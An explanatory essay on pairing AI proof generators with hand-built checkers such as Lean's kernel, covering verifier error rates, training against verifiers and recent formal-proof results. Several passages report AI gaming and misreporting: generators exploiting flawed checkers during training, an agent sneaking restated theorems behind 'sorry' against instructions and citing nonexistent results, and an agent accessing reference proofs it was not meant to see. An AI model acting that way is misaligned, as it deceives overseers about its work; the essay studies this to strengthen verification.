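# Learned generators and hand-built verifiers: will the division of labor last?

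## Generators, checkers and the bitter lesson

Many of the strongest results of artificial intelligence in mathematics and programming come from two programs working together. A neural network proposes an answer, such as a proof, a construction or a piece of code. A conventional program, written by people, then accepts or rejects it using fixed rules. Szeider (2026), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, summarizes the approach as "let the LLM propose, let the solver check". An LLM is a large language model, and a solver is a program that solves formally stated problems by exact search. Because the solver rejects wrong answers, a generator that is usually wrong can still be useful.

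Learned systems have replaced hand-written ones in one field after another for decades, so it is a little surprising that a hand-written program makes the final decision on a learned generator's output. Whether this arrangement will last depends on what checkers do and on how good a learned substitute would have to be.

### Factoring and multiplying

Someone with a calculator could factor 1,022,117 by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and so on through the primes, and would reach the answer, 1,009 × 1,013, at the 169th prime. Checking that answer takes one multiplication. The gap between finding and checking widens as the numbers grow. A laptop multiplies two 300-digit numbers in far less than a second, but no published method lets ordinary computers factor a well-chosen 600-digit product in any practical time.

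The *generator* is whatever proposes the pair, whether a trial-division program, a neural network or a person making a lucky guess. The *checker* is a conventional program that multiplies the two numbers and compares the result with 1,022,117, regardless of how the pair was found. A *learned verifier* is a model that does the same job after being trained on many right and wrong examples. Multiplication doesn't need one, but a learned verifier may be the only automatic option for an argument written in English, because nobody has managed to write down adequate rules for judging one.

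If a program is asked whether 1,022,117 has any factors besides 1 and itself and answers only "yes", the user must either trust it or redo the search. If the program also prints a pair of such factors whose product is 1,022,117, the user can confirm the answer with one multiplication. This extra output is called a *certificate*.

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong candidate, and *complete* if it accepts every correct one. A checker can have one property without the other. A multiplication checker that checks products exactly but rejects every number longer than ten digits is sound but incomplete. Casting out nines, which compares only the remainders after division by nine, is complete but unsound, because it accepts every correct product but also about one in nine random wrong ones. The share of wrong candidates that a checker accepts is its *false-accept rate*.

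The *specification* is the formal statement of what a candidate must satisfy, and people get it wrong more often than they get multiplication wrong. For example, if the specification is "two whole numbers whose product is 1,022,117", a generator can submit 1 and 1,022,117. The checker correctly accepts that pair, because the person who wrote the specification forgot to require that both numbers exceed 1. The generator has *gamed the checker*, meaning that it got an answer accepted without doing what the checker was meant to test. Such mistakes enter during *formalization*, the translation of an ordinary-language statement or proof into a form that a checker can read.

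The last item is the *trusted base*, which is everything that must work correctly for an acceptance to be reliable. Here it includes the multiplication routine, the compiler, the specification and the processor. The processor is included because hardware can be faulty too. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes a version of the Pentium chip that divided some numbers wrongly because a lookup table in the hardware was incomplete.

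### When checking is cheaper than finding

Factoring is a convenient example because checking an answer takes so much less effort than finding it, but the difference is not as large for every task. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei sorts tasks by how these two efforts compare. A sudoku takes many trials to solve but can be checked at a glance. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, and making sure that someone else's data-processing script works takes about as much as writing it. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

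Preparation can move a task along this scale. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and that a good set of test cases does nearly the same for a coding exercise. Someone has to do the work of preparing the key or the tests in advance, which is worthwhile when they can be used to check thousands of candidate solutions.

Formal proof is an extreme case. Barendregt and Wiedijk explain in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* that whether a statement has a proof is in general undecidable, so no program can answer the question for every statement, but whether a given text is a proof of a given statement is decidable. A program can check a formal proof line by line because each line must follow from earlier lines by one of a small number of rules, whereas a search for a proof is not guaranteed to end.

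Wei draws a bolder claim from the asymmetry, "verifier's law": the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily answers can be checked, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is easy to verify when people agree on what counts as correct and checks are fast, can run in parallel, have little noise, and give a graded score. As evidence, Wei cites the benchmarks of the past decade, most of which were easy to verify and which AI has since solved. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since Wei also notes that a benchmark without most of these properties would struggle to become popular, so popular benchmarks were already selected for being easy to verify. The argument from training is better, because a network improves through many small corrections, and a fast, reliable check supplies many of them.

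### What a small error rate does

A verifier that lets through one wrong answer in a hundred sounds good. How good it is depends on how many wrong answers it has to face. Let a share p of the candidates be correct, and let the verifier accept all the correct ones and a share f of the wrong ones. Out of all candidates, a share p is then correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. So:

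share of accepted candidates that is wrong = (1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

If one candidate in a thousand is correct on a hard problem (p = 0.001), then 100,000 candidates include 100 correct ones and 99,900 wrong ones. A verifier that accepts 1% of wrong candidates (f = 0.01) would accept 999 of them along with the 100 correct ones, so about 91% of the 1,099 accepted candidates would be wrong.

To bring that figure down to 1%, f must fall a thousandfold, to about 1 in 100,000. The tolerable false-accept rate is roughly p times the acceptable share of errors among accepted answers, so a harder problem needs a proportionately better verifier. If f is exactly 0, no accepted answer is wrong, whatever p is, so a sound checker can be useful even when the generator is almost always wrong.

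| Share of candidates that is correct | Wrong among accepted, f = 1 in 100 | Wrong among accepted, f = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 0.009% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 91% |

More computing power does not make up for a verifier that accepts wrong candidates. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the general case, in which the verifier accepts only a share τ of the correct candidates. The correct share of what it accepts is then τp / (τp + f(1 − p)). A system that draws N candidates and submits a random accepted one succeeds with that probability multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepted at least one. Extra samples raise only the chance of an acceptance. In the example above, 100 samples give about a 6% chance of submitting a correct answer, and both 1,000 and a million give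 9%. With a sound and complete checker, 1,000 samples give 63% and 5,000 give more than 99%.

False rejections do less harm than false accepts. If a sound checker rejects half of the correct candidates, the generator needs about twice as many attempts, but every candidate that passes is still correct. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make this point in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* by comparing proof checkers, which they treat as free of false accepts, with unit tests, which run a program on a few chosen inputs. They had models of different strength write short programs, kept those that passed a benchmark's standard tests, and ran these through a much larger hidden test suite. Weaker models had more wrong programs among those kept, as the formula predicts for a lower p. When the researchers added a penalty for each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts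 was often below ten. The problems that need many attempts are the hard ones, and a program that passes after many attempts at a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

The formula uses a single f, as if every wrong answer had the same chance of getting past a verifier. Real learned verifiers make the same mistakes as one another, so requiring several to agree helps less than the formula implies. With a single f, three verifiers that each let through 1 in 100 wrong answers could together let through 1 in a million if all three had to agree. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on a set of competition problems got past at least six of eight language-model judges. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a measurement in which nine leading models, used as judges, were worth about two independent votes.

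### Training against the verifier

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed generator, but developers often use the verifier's results to train it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several candidates for each problem, the verifier scores each one 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring candidates more likely in future. This training can change both p and f.

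Random errors do little harm to training. A wrong candidate receives an average reward of f and a correct one an average of 1 minus the false-rejection rate, so correct candidates still receive more. Gupta and Joshi give the size of this advantage as 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. With f = 0.01 and no false rejections, the learning signal keeps 99% of its strength. In this idealized case, the verifier that was useless for picking out the rare correct answer works well for training.

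Systematic errors are different. Casting out nines, for example, always accepts a correct product with two neighboring digits swapped, because the swap changes the number by a multiple of nine. A generator rewarded for passing this test can learn to produce any number with the right remainder, which is easier than learning to multiply. As it does so, a larger share of its wrong answers pass the test, and f rises from one in nine toward 1.

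In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this effect on purpose. They trained models on sums of decimal numbers with a verifier altered to accept any answer close enough to the true one. By about step 50, the false-accept rate was nearly 1, almost every attempt earned a reward, and learning stalled. In another run, the verifier accepted anything containing the word "python". The model began writing imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Such a collapse can happen even when the initial false-accept rate is very low, so measuring f before training does little to predict f afterwards.

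Training against a flawed checker does not always make a generator exploit it more. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training on programming problems whose tests had accidental gaps. In 12 to 14% of the groups of attempts in which at least one program passed, every passing program was wrong, so all the reward went to bad code. Even so, exploitation did not detectably grow over the training measured, and the wrong programs were of kinds the model had already been writing. Growth seems to depend on whether the generator can find an easy pattern that the checker reliably accepts by mistake. A sound checker never accepts output that violates the specification, so the generator can exploit only flaws in the specification itself.

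### Small checkers before neural networks

The division of labor predates learned generators. In the late 1960s, the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began the proof-checking system Automath. Its users had to supply every detail of a proof, and the program only checked it. De Bruijn had an answer to the objection that proof-checking programs have bugs like any others, and Barendregt and Wiedijk turned it into a criterion. A formal proof may run to megabytes, but the program that checks it can be small, because it only has to verify that each step obeys one of a few rules. A doubter can read a program that small or write another one. A system meets the *de Bruijn criterion* if a small program can independently check its proofs in this way.

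Robin Milner's proof checker at Stanford, LCF (1972), kept running out of memory because it stored whole proofs. Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* describes how Milner got around this in the successor system at Edinburgh, which performed each step of a proof and then discarded it, keeping only the theorem. To stop anyone from simply declaring a theorem, Milner made "theorem" a protected data type in the programming language. Its only ready-made values were axioms, and only the rules of inference could produce new ones. This protected part is called the *kernel*. People could write search procedures as elaborate and unreliable as they liked, because the worst a bad one could do was fail to produce a theorem.

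Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, compares the two designs. Under the de Bruijn criterion, a skeptic gets a complete proof and can check it with their own program. The LCF design leaves no such record, so the skeptic has to trust the kernel. Neither helps if the definitions or the theorem statement are wrong. Paulson also wants proofs that people can read, partly because a reader who sees an unexpected step in the argument may notice a bad definition.

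A small checker isn't necessarily sound either. HOL, a descendant of LCF, originally had a flaw in its rules for introducing new definitions. The rules seemed "obviously correct", in Gordon's words, until two people independently noticed the flaw. A permitted definition could make the same constant provably equal to both true and false, and anything can be proved from such a contradiction. Adding conditions to the rules fixed the flaw.

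In 1997, Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* extended the idea from mathematics to computer security. Suppose a computer receives a program from an unknown sender and must decide whether to run it. The receiver publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a program may touch, and the sender supplies a proof that the program obeys it. The receiver derives from the program the logical formula that must be true for the program to be safe, then checks that the proof proves that formula. A proof written for a different program therefore fails, and if someone tampers with both program and proof but the check still succeeds, the altered program is also safe. The receiver does not need to trust the sender, who does all the hard work and has to do it only once.

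The receiver still has to trust the checker and the policy. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) tried to make this trusted base as small as possible for a real processor, and got it under 2,700 lines of code. Comparable systems for running Java programs needed between 50,000 and 200,000. The specification of what "safe" means took 1,865 lines, more than all the code for checking it, and most of those lines described what each machine instruction does. If the specification contained an error, a valid proof would establish the wrong theorem.

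Certifying algorithms brought the same approach to everyday computing. McConnell and colleagues call the idea ancient, since al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra already described a partial check on multiplication. In 1993 a researcher sent Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher a network of points and lines that their software library, LEDA, had declared impossible to draw without crossings, along with a drawing that had none. The algorithm was correct, but its implementation had a bug that took the two some days to find. Afterwards they made it a design principle for the whole library that a program should justify its answers in a way the user can easily check. When a network can be drawn without crossings, the improved program supplies a layout, which the user can confirm with a simple count of points, lines and regions. When it can't, the program points to one of two small forbidden patterns inside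 the network.

Their example of the greatest common divisor shows how little the user has to understand. Suppose a program reports that the largest number dividing both 252 and 198 is 18, and adds the certificate 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198. The user checks that 18 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18, so no common divisor can be larger. The user doesn't need to know the theorem that such an equation always exists. McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred algorithms that supply certificates like this, but they say that for many problems nobody has yet thought of a good one.

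None of these schemes depends on where the candidate came from. Milner's search procedures, Necula's unknown code supplier and LEDA's buggy code were all untrusted generators, so when neural networks became good enough to propose proofs and programs, they could fill a role that already existed.

### The bitter lesson

The case against expecting hand-written programs to last comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton argues that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that use computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. A researcher who takes the available computing power as fixed can improve a system only by adding human knowledge to it. But over a slightly longer period than one research project, far more computing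 power becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it overtakes the one built on human knowledge.

Sutton cites four fields in which methods that relied on computation beat methods built on human knowledge. In chess, researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game's structure, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Some 20 years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go, where researchers had put enormous effort into using knowledge of the game to avoid search. In speech recognition in the 1970s, statistical models that did much more computation beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later went further in the same direction. Computer vision replaced hand-designed methods based on edges, "generalized cylinders" and image features with neural networks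 that build in little more than convolution (applying the same small filter all over an image) and a few invariances.

In each case Sutton describes, researchers built their knowledge into the system. This helped in the short term and satisfied them, but progress then leveled off, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search and learning. He says that knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle, but in practice they compete for researchers' time, and built-in knowledge complicates a system in ways that make it harder to scale. He advises building in only "meta-methods", by which a system can discover the complexity of the world for itself. Sutton generalizes from a handful of histories and doesn't say how far the lesson applies beyond games and perception.

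Proof kernels now work alongside some of the most computation-intensive systems in existence, and a bigger generator only gives them more to check. Yet they seem to conflict with the bitter lesson, because people wrote them, they contain those people's understanding of logic, and they do not improve with experience. They may be a real exception to the lesson, or a kind of program that the lesson was never about. It is also unclear whether a learned verifier will replace them. It would need a false-accept rate that is low enough for hard problems and stays low while a generator trains against it.

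## Lean theorem provers from AlphaProof to general models

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers replaced nearly every part of the leading neural theorem provers except the proof checker. The checker is part of Lean, a proof assistant and programming language in which definitions, theorems and proofs are all code. In the tradition of Automath and LCF, Lean has a small kernel that must check and accept every proof, whatever its source.

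### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a complete Lean theorem with a three-line proof. It states that if "p and q" is true, then so is "q and p" (the symbol ∧ means "and"):

```lean
theorem swap_halves (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  exact h.right
  exact h.left
```

The first line states the theorem. It introduces two propositions, p and q, and an assumption h that "p and q" holds. The claim to prove, "q and p", comes after the last colon. The word `by` opens the proof, which is a list of commands called *tactics*. Lean runs the tactics in order and keeps a list of goals, the claims that still need a proof. The tactic `constructor` splits the original goal into two, q and p. The next line proves q from the right half of h, and the last line proves p from the left half. No goals remain, so the proof is finished.

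Tactics are instructions for building a proof. A part of Lean called the *elaborator* carries them out and assembles a *proof term*, which here amounts to `And.intro h.right h.left`. The rule `And.intro` combines proofs of two claims into a proof of both. The kernel then checks the term. It determines that `h.right` proves q and `h.left` proves p, so the whole term proves "q and p", which matches the statement. Lean reports an error if the last two lines are swapped, because the first goal is q and `h.left` proves p.

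Most useful tactics do more than these: `linarith` looks for proofs of inequalities, and `ring` proves algebraic identities. Anyone can write a new tactic, and it may contain bugs or call a neural network. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that this doesn't enlarge the trusted base, because the tactic must still produce a term in the kernel's language. Lean can also export the term for another program to check, which meets the de Bruijn criterion. Without that step, users also have to trust the parser and the elaborator, which translate the statement as well as the proof.

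Someone who can't yet prove a step can write `sorry` in its place. Lean accepts the step with a warning, so a mathematician can outline a proof as a series of smaller claims and prove them later. `sorry` uses an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove anything. A theorem without `sorry` in its own proof may still depend on an earlier lemma that uses it. The command `#print axioms` shows this by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. For the example above, the list is empty. Ordinary mathematics often needs up to three standard axioms. One makes equivalent propositions equal, another makes related objects equal once they are grouped together (as 1 and 13 are on a clock), and the third picks an element from any nonempty collection. If the list contains any other axiom, the theorem is only as reliable as that axiom.

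The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately malicious ones and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. The user writes a trusted file that contains the theorem statement with `sorry` in place of a proof, and the generator submits a second file with the proof filled in. Comparator builds the second file in a sandbox, then confirms that the statement and all the definitions behind it match the trusted file exactly, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. Kernels occasionally have bugs, so the strictest setting runs several independently written ones. The user must still trust Lean's logic, the sandbox, comparator itself and the statement in the trusted file.

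### AlphaProof

AlphaProof treated proving a theorem in Lean as a single-player game. A position was the current list of goals, a move was a tactic, and the player won when no goals remained. Google DeepMind announced the system in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) and published its methods in *Nature* in November 2025 as *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. AlphaProof combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero, the algorithm DeepMind had used to master chess, shogi and Go. In AlphaZero, a network suggests moves and estimates how good each position is, and a tree search uses both to decide which lines of play to explore.

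Unlike a chess move, a tactic such as `constructor` turns one goal into several, all of which need a proof. According to *AlphaProof Paper* (2025), a reader's notes on a blog post by the co-author Julian Schrittwieser, the designers added a special node to the search tree for this case. The node took its value from the hardest new goal, since proving the easy ones doesn't help if the hard one fails. The network was an encoder-decoder model, in which one part reads the input and another writes the output.

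Training such a system takes many problems, and people had written little mathematics in Lean. DeepMind therefore fine-tuned its Gemini language model to translate problem statements from English into Lean. The research engineer Thomas Hubert put the number of problems at one million in Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024). The press release for the *Nature* paper, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives 80 million formal statements, presumably because each problem yielded many formal versions. AlphaProof tried both to prove and to disprove each statement, since none came with a proof, and training reinforced its language model with every proof that Lean verified.

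This arrangement worked even with bad translations, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite mathematical claim, and a verified proof or disproof of it is a correct example of reasoning in Lean. The reward was also hard to exploit, because an invalid proof could earn it only through a bug in the checker.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training during the contest. It generated variations of a problem, proved those it could, and learned from the proofs until it found a full solution to the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for pre-university students, it solved two algebra problems and one in number theory. Only five contestants solved the hardest of the three. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of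 42, one point short of a gold medal.

Google DeepMind's systems worked under different conditions from the contestants. Students get two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems solved one problem within minutes and needed up to three days for the others. People also translated the six problems into formal language by hand, so an error by the translation model could not spoil the result. Some of the problems ask for an answer, such as all pairs of numbers with some property, and Lean can only check a proof about a proposed answer. According to a passage of the *Nature* paper that a participant quotes in the forum thread begun by Wieser (2025), *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, the team got hundreds of candidate answers for these problems from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, and the correct answer was among them every time.

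DeepMind used a Gemini model for the 2025 contest that wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without Lean. General models were also becoming useful inside Lean. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a specialized Lean prover from the company Harmonic, together produced a formal proof for one of the many open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sothanaphan calls it the first of these problems that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system working autonomously.

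### A general model and a compiler

In May 2026, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues at DeepMind described a much simpler way to generate proofs (*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*). The basic agent in their framework, AlphaProof Nexus, is Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general language model, with a tool for editing a Lean file. The file starts with the theorem statement and `sorry` in place of a proof, and markers show which parts the model may change.

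The model reasons about the problem, edits the file and gets Lean's response. If the file doesn't compile, the model uses the error message to guide its next edit. If a session ends with a `sorry` still in the file, the model adds a comment on what it has learned, and the next session starts from that file. After each session, a program called SafeVerify checks that the theorem is unchanged and that the file adds no extra axioms. If the check fails, the agent discards the file and returns to the previous version. The search ends when a file passes and contains no `sorry`.

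For their main experiments, the researchers used a more elaborate agent with two additions. It could send individual goals to AlphaProof, which returned a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. It also kept a shared collection of unfinished proofs and chose which to develop further. Lean can't determine which of two incomplete proofs is more promising, so a cheaper language model ranked them in batches of seven, and the agent turned the rankings into scores like chess ratings. A bad ranking could waste money but could not get a false theorem accepted.

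The team ran this agent on all 353 Erdős problems with Lean statements in Formal Conjectures, a public collection. It solved nine, or 2.5%, including two questions that had been open for 56 years. Experts then confirmed that each Lean statement matched the original question. The computing cost was a few hundred dollars per solved problem, but this excludes the money spent on the 344 unsolved problems, even though nobody knew in advance which nine the agent could solve.

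The second target was the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalog of number sequences and conjectures about them. Gemini translated 492 open questions from it into Lean. A machine translation can easily define the wrong sequence, so the agent first had to prove that the formal definition produced the first few terms listed in the catalog. It then proved 44 conjectures, or 9%, counting only those that a manual review found correctly translated and previously unproved.

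Some of the failures would have looked like successes without a checker. The researchers examined the highest-rated unfinished proofs for a random sample of unsolved problems. Often the agent had restated the original theorem in slightly different words as a helper lemma, then put `sorry` in place of the lemma's proof. It did this despite instructions not to. In other cases the agent left a lemma unproved, claiming it was a known result from the literature, but the researchers found that no such result existed. A human referee might have believed an invented citation in an ordinary paper, but in Lean an unproved lemma shows up in the list of axioms however plausible its description is.

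The researchers then tried simpler agents on the nine solved problems. The basic agent solved all nine with 100 independent attempts at each. The elaborate agent was two to five times cheaper than the basic one on problems 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on the other seven. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic agent with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine, so the strength of the general model mattered more than the design around it.

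This comparison is limited because AlphaProof ran in tree-search mode, without the training on variations that it had used at the olympiad. The nine problems were also ones the elaborate agent had already solved, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the basic agent would have solved any of the other 344. Tsoukalas and colleagues were surprised by how well the basic agent did. They had chosen the elaborate design because simple loops performed poorly on competition problems when they planned the work, and they expect its remaining advantage to shrink as language models improve.

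### Erdős problem 125

Let A be the set of whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13, 27, ...), and let B be the same for base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, 20, 21, 64, ...). Let A+B be the set of all sums of a member of A and a member of B. *Problem #125*, an unofficial copy of the entry in the online catalog of Erdős problems, asks, "Does A+B have positive density?" Roughly, this means whether the sums make up a definite share of all whole numbers or become vanishingly rare.

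A has about N^0.63 members up to N and B has about N^0.5, which gives around N^1.13 pairs. That is more than enough to reach every number up to N if the sums don't overlap too much, but the count alone doesn't settle the question. Small cases are encouraging too, since every number from 0 to 61 is such a sum. Hasler and Melfi (2024) report in *On sums of distinct powers of 3 and 4* that Erdős conjectured in 1996 that the density is positive.

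The first gap is at 62 and 63. The largest member of A below 81 (3⁴) is 40, and the largest member of B below 64 (4³) is 21. They add up to 61, and the next member of either set is 64. Wider gaps appear wherever a power of 3 and a power of 4 nearly coincide. If both are close to N, the smaller members of A reach only about N/2 and those of B only about N/3, so there are no sums between roughly 5N/6 and N, and about a sixth of the numbers up to N are missing.

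Such near-coincidences happen infinitely often, and the agent's proof uses them in an induction that thins out the set further at each larger scale. The share of numbers that are sums therefore keeps falling to new lows, below any positive bound, so Erdős's conjecture is false. In the example run printed by Tsoukalas and colleagues, AlphaProof proved every goal except one, which asserted the density result in a single step. Gemini broke this goal into smaller lemmas, one about powers of 3 and 4 being close together and another about the gaps at those scales. AlphaProof then proved the remaining goals.

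The word "density" was ambiguous in the original question. The *natural density* of a set is the limit that its share of the numbers up to N approaches as N grows, and some sets have no such limit. For example, numbers whose first digit is 1 make up a ninth of the numbers up to 999 but more than half of those up to 1,999. As N grows, their share keeps falling back to about 1/9, the set's *lower density*, and rising back to about 5/9, its *upper density*, so the set has no natural density. It therefore has positive density under the second and third definitions but not under the first.

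The first Lean version of problem 125 used natural density, and the agent found a proof. Under that reading, showing that the proportion of integers in the set has no limit would have been enough to answer "no", although a mathematician would probably find that answer unsatisfying. The formal statement was then changed to use lower density, and the agent solved that version too. The same ambiguity in problem 741 was resolved with upper density, so no single rule for interpreting "density" would have settled both cases. Lean checked all the proofs correctly, but it could not check whether the formal statements matched the intended questions.

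The agent also had to supply the answer. The formal statement contains a slot for "true" or "false", followed by a claim that the slot is equivalent to the lower density being positive. The agent fills the slot and then proves the equivalence. A wrong guess only wastes effort, because it can't be proved. But if the agent put the density claim itself in the slot, the kernel would accept the proof, since any claim is equivalent to itself, so someone has to read the answer as well as the statement.

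A different kind of error occurred with a question from the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems. The agent solved a version about real-valued functions, but Green then explained that the challenge concerned complex-valued ones. The agent couldn't immediately prove the intended version. A numerical search found a possible counterexample, which the researchers wrote out in Lean, and the agent proved that it was valid.

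### Which parts disappeared

The basic agent of 2026 does AlphaProof's job with far fewer specialized parts:

| Part | AlphaProof, 2024 | Basic agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Language model trained to choose Lean tactics | General language model |
| Training problems | Up to 80 million machine-translated statements | None specific to the agent |
| Search | AlphaZero's tree search, one tactic at a time | Independent attempts that edit a whole file |
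| Splitting a goal | Special nodes in the search tree | The model writes its own lemmas |
| When stuck | More training, on variations of the problem | More sessions, with notes from earlier ones |
| Use of failed attempts | The search tries other tactics | The model reads the error message |
| Final check | Lean's kernel | Lean's kernel, plus SafeVerify |

The only hand-built parts left in the generator are a prompt, an editing tool and a loop. Some of the old machinery may now be part of the general model's training, because developers commonly train such models with verifiable rewards, and Lean proofs are an obvious source of them. The agent still relies on a great deal of human work in Lean's mathematical library and in tactics such as `linarith`. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the agent's successes cluster in areas where that library is mature.

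Meanwhile the hand-built part of the checker has grown. AlphaProof chose tactics for a fixed statement, which left it few ways to alter the problem. A general model that edits a whole file could change the theorem, add a convenient axiom or redefine a symbol, and the kernel would correctly accept a proof of the wrong thing. Developers have therefore added more fixed rules around the kernel. *MerLean-Prover* (2026), which also runs general models in a loop, counts a problem as solved only if the theorem's statement is unchanged and its proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

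These rules can't show where a proof came from. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) compared each accepted proof with a reference proof that the agent was not supposed to see. Some matched almost character for character, which showed that the agent had gained access to the reference. Those proofs were valid but useless for measuring the agent's ability.

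### PutnamBench

PutnamBench, a standard test for these systems, shows how fast generators have improved. Its problems come from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in North America that is so hard that the median score is typically zero out of 120. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin translated the problems by hand into Lean and two other proof languages, and the Lean set now has 672. When the benchmark appeared in July 2024, Tsoukalas (2024) reported that the methods tested had solved only one of the 640 Lean problems between them.

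The *PutnamBench* page shows a proof that GPT-4o wrote for one of the benchmark's easiest problems. The task is to show that any product ab, where a and b are whole numbers of at least 2, can be written as xy + xz + yz + 1 with x, y and z positive. GPT-4o only had to find values that work, and it chose x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1. Lean's hand-written tactics `linarith` and `ring` then confirmed that the three numbers are positive and that the equation holds.

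In G-Research's *The Three Horsemen*, the best setup of general coding agents working in Lean proved 213 of the benchmark's Putnam problems, which would have earned third place on the leaderboard around December 2025. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that the company's system proved all 672 on August 25, 2026, at an average of about $74 per problem and a maximum of $1,469. By October, three more systems had done the same. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) lists full scores for the system of that name and for Harmonic's prover. The third is the FORALL agent, which uses Anthropic's general model Opus 5. Opus 5 worked from statements that included the answers, which makes many problems easier because about 60% of Putnam problems require finding an answer as well as proving it.

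These scores took very different amounts of checking. Aleph called Lean an average of 2,538 times per problem, and 37,061 times on one of them. Opus 5 needed a median of seven compilations and never more than 56. A call and a compilation may not involve the same amount of work, but seven compilations is closer to how a careful programmer uses a compiler than to a blind search. On problems of this difficulty, a strong model no longer needs the checker to pick out one correct proof from thousands of wrong ones.

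A more elaborate generator still helps on harder problems. The Lean community runs a newer test, described in lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, which uses comparator to verify proofs of difficult theorems, most of which have known proofs on paper. Axiom Prover ranks first on lean-eval, with 264 of 304 problems solved. *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, which lists a lower score of 246 for that prover, gives GPT-5.6's official score as 112. Its own system, which adds separate stages for solving, reviewing and verifying, reached 251. Scaffolding that is no longer needed for Putnam problems is still useful here, much as DeepMind's elaborate agent was cheaper on Erdős problem 125.

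A proof that passes today may fail on next year's version of Lean. One participant in the thread that Wieser started copied a published AlphaProof proof and got an error, because a tactic it used had since changed. When PutnamBench moved to a newer version of Lean in September 2026, an agent had to repair 170 of Opus 5's 672 proofs. These were false rejections, since the theorems were still true and the repairs changed only the proofs.

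Errors in the statements are more serious. While working through PutnamBench, Aleph found 28 problems, about 4% of the total, in which the Lean statement did not match the English one. Logical Intelligence checked the proposed corrections by hand, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28. People had written these statements, cross-checked them and used them in public for two years. Aleph could spot the mismatches because it had the English text, which Lean's kernel does not receive.

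## The Riemann hypothesis proof and the question of what was stated

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, accompanied by a four-page note instead of a paper. Nobody had read all of it. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Mathlib is Lean's main mathematics library, and human experts review it.

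The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as input and encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, have real part 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this implies the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value.

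The certification went quickly partly because the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had already published a list of things to check in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena blog, November 12, 2026). He was responding to OpenAI's release in October of 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Buzzard, anyone who hears that Lean has checked a theorem should ask whether the Lean statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean.

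### Is the statement right?

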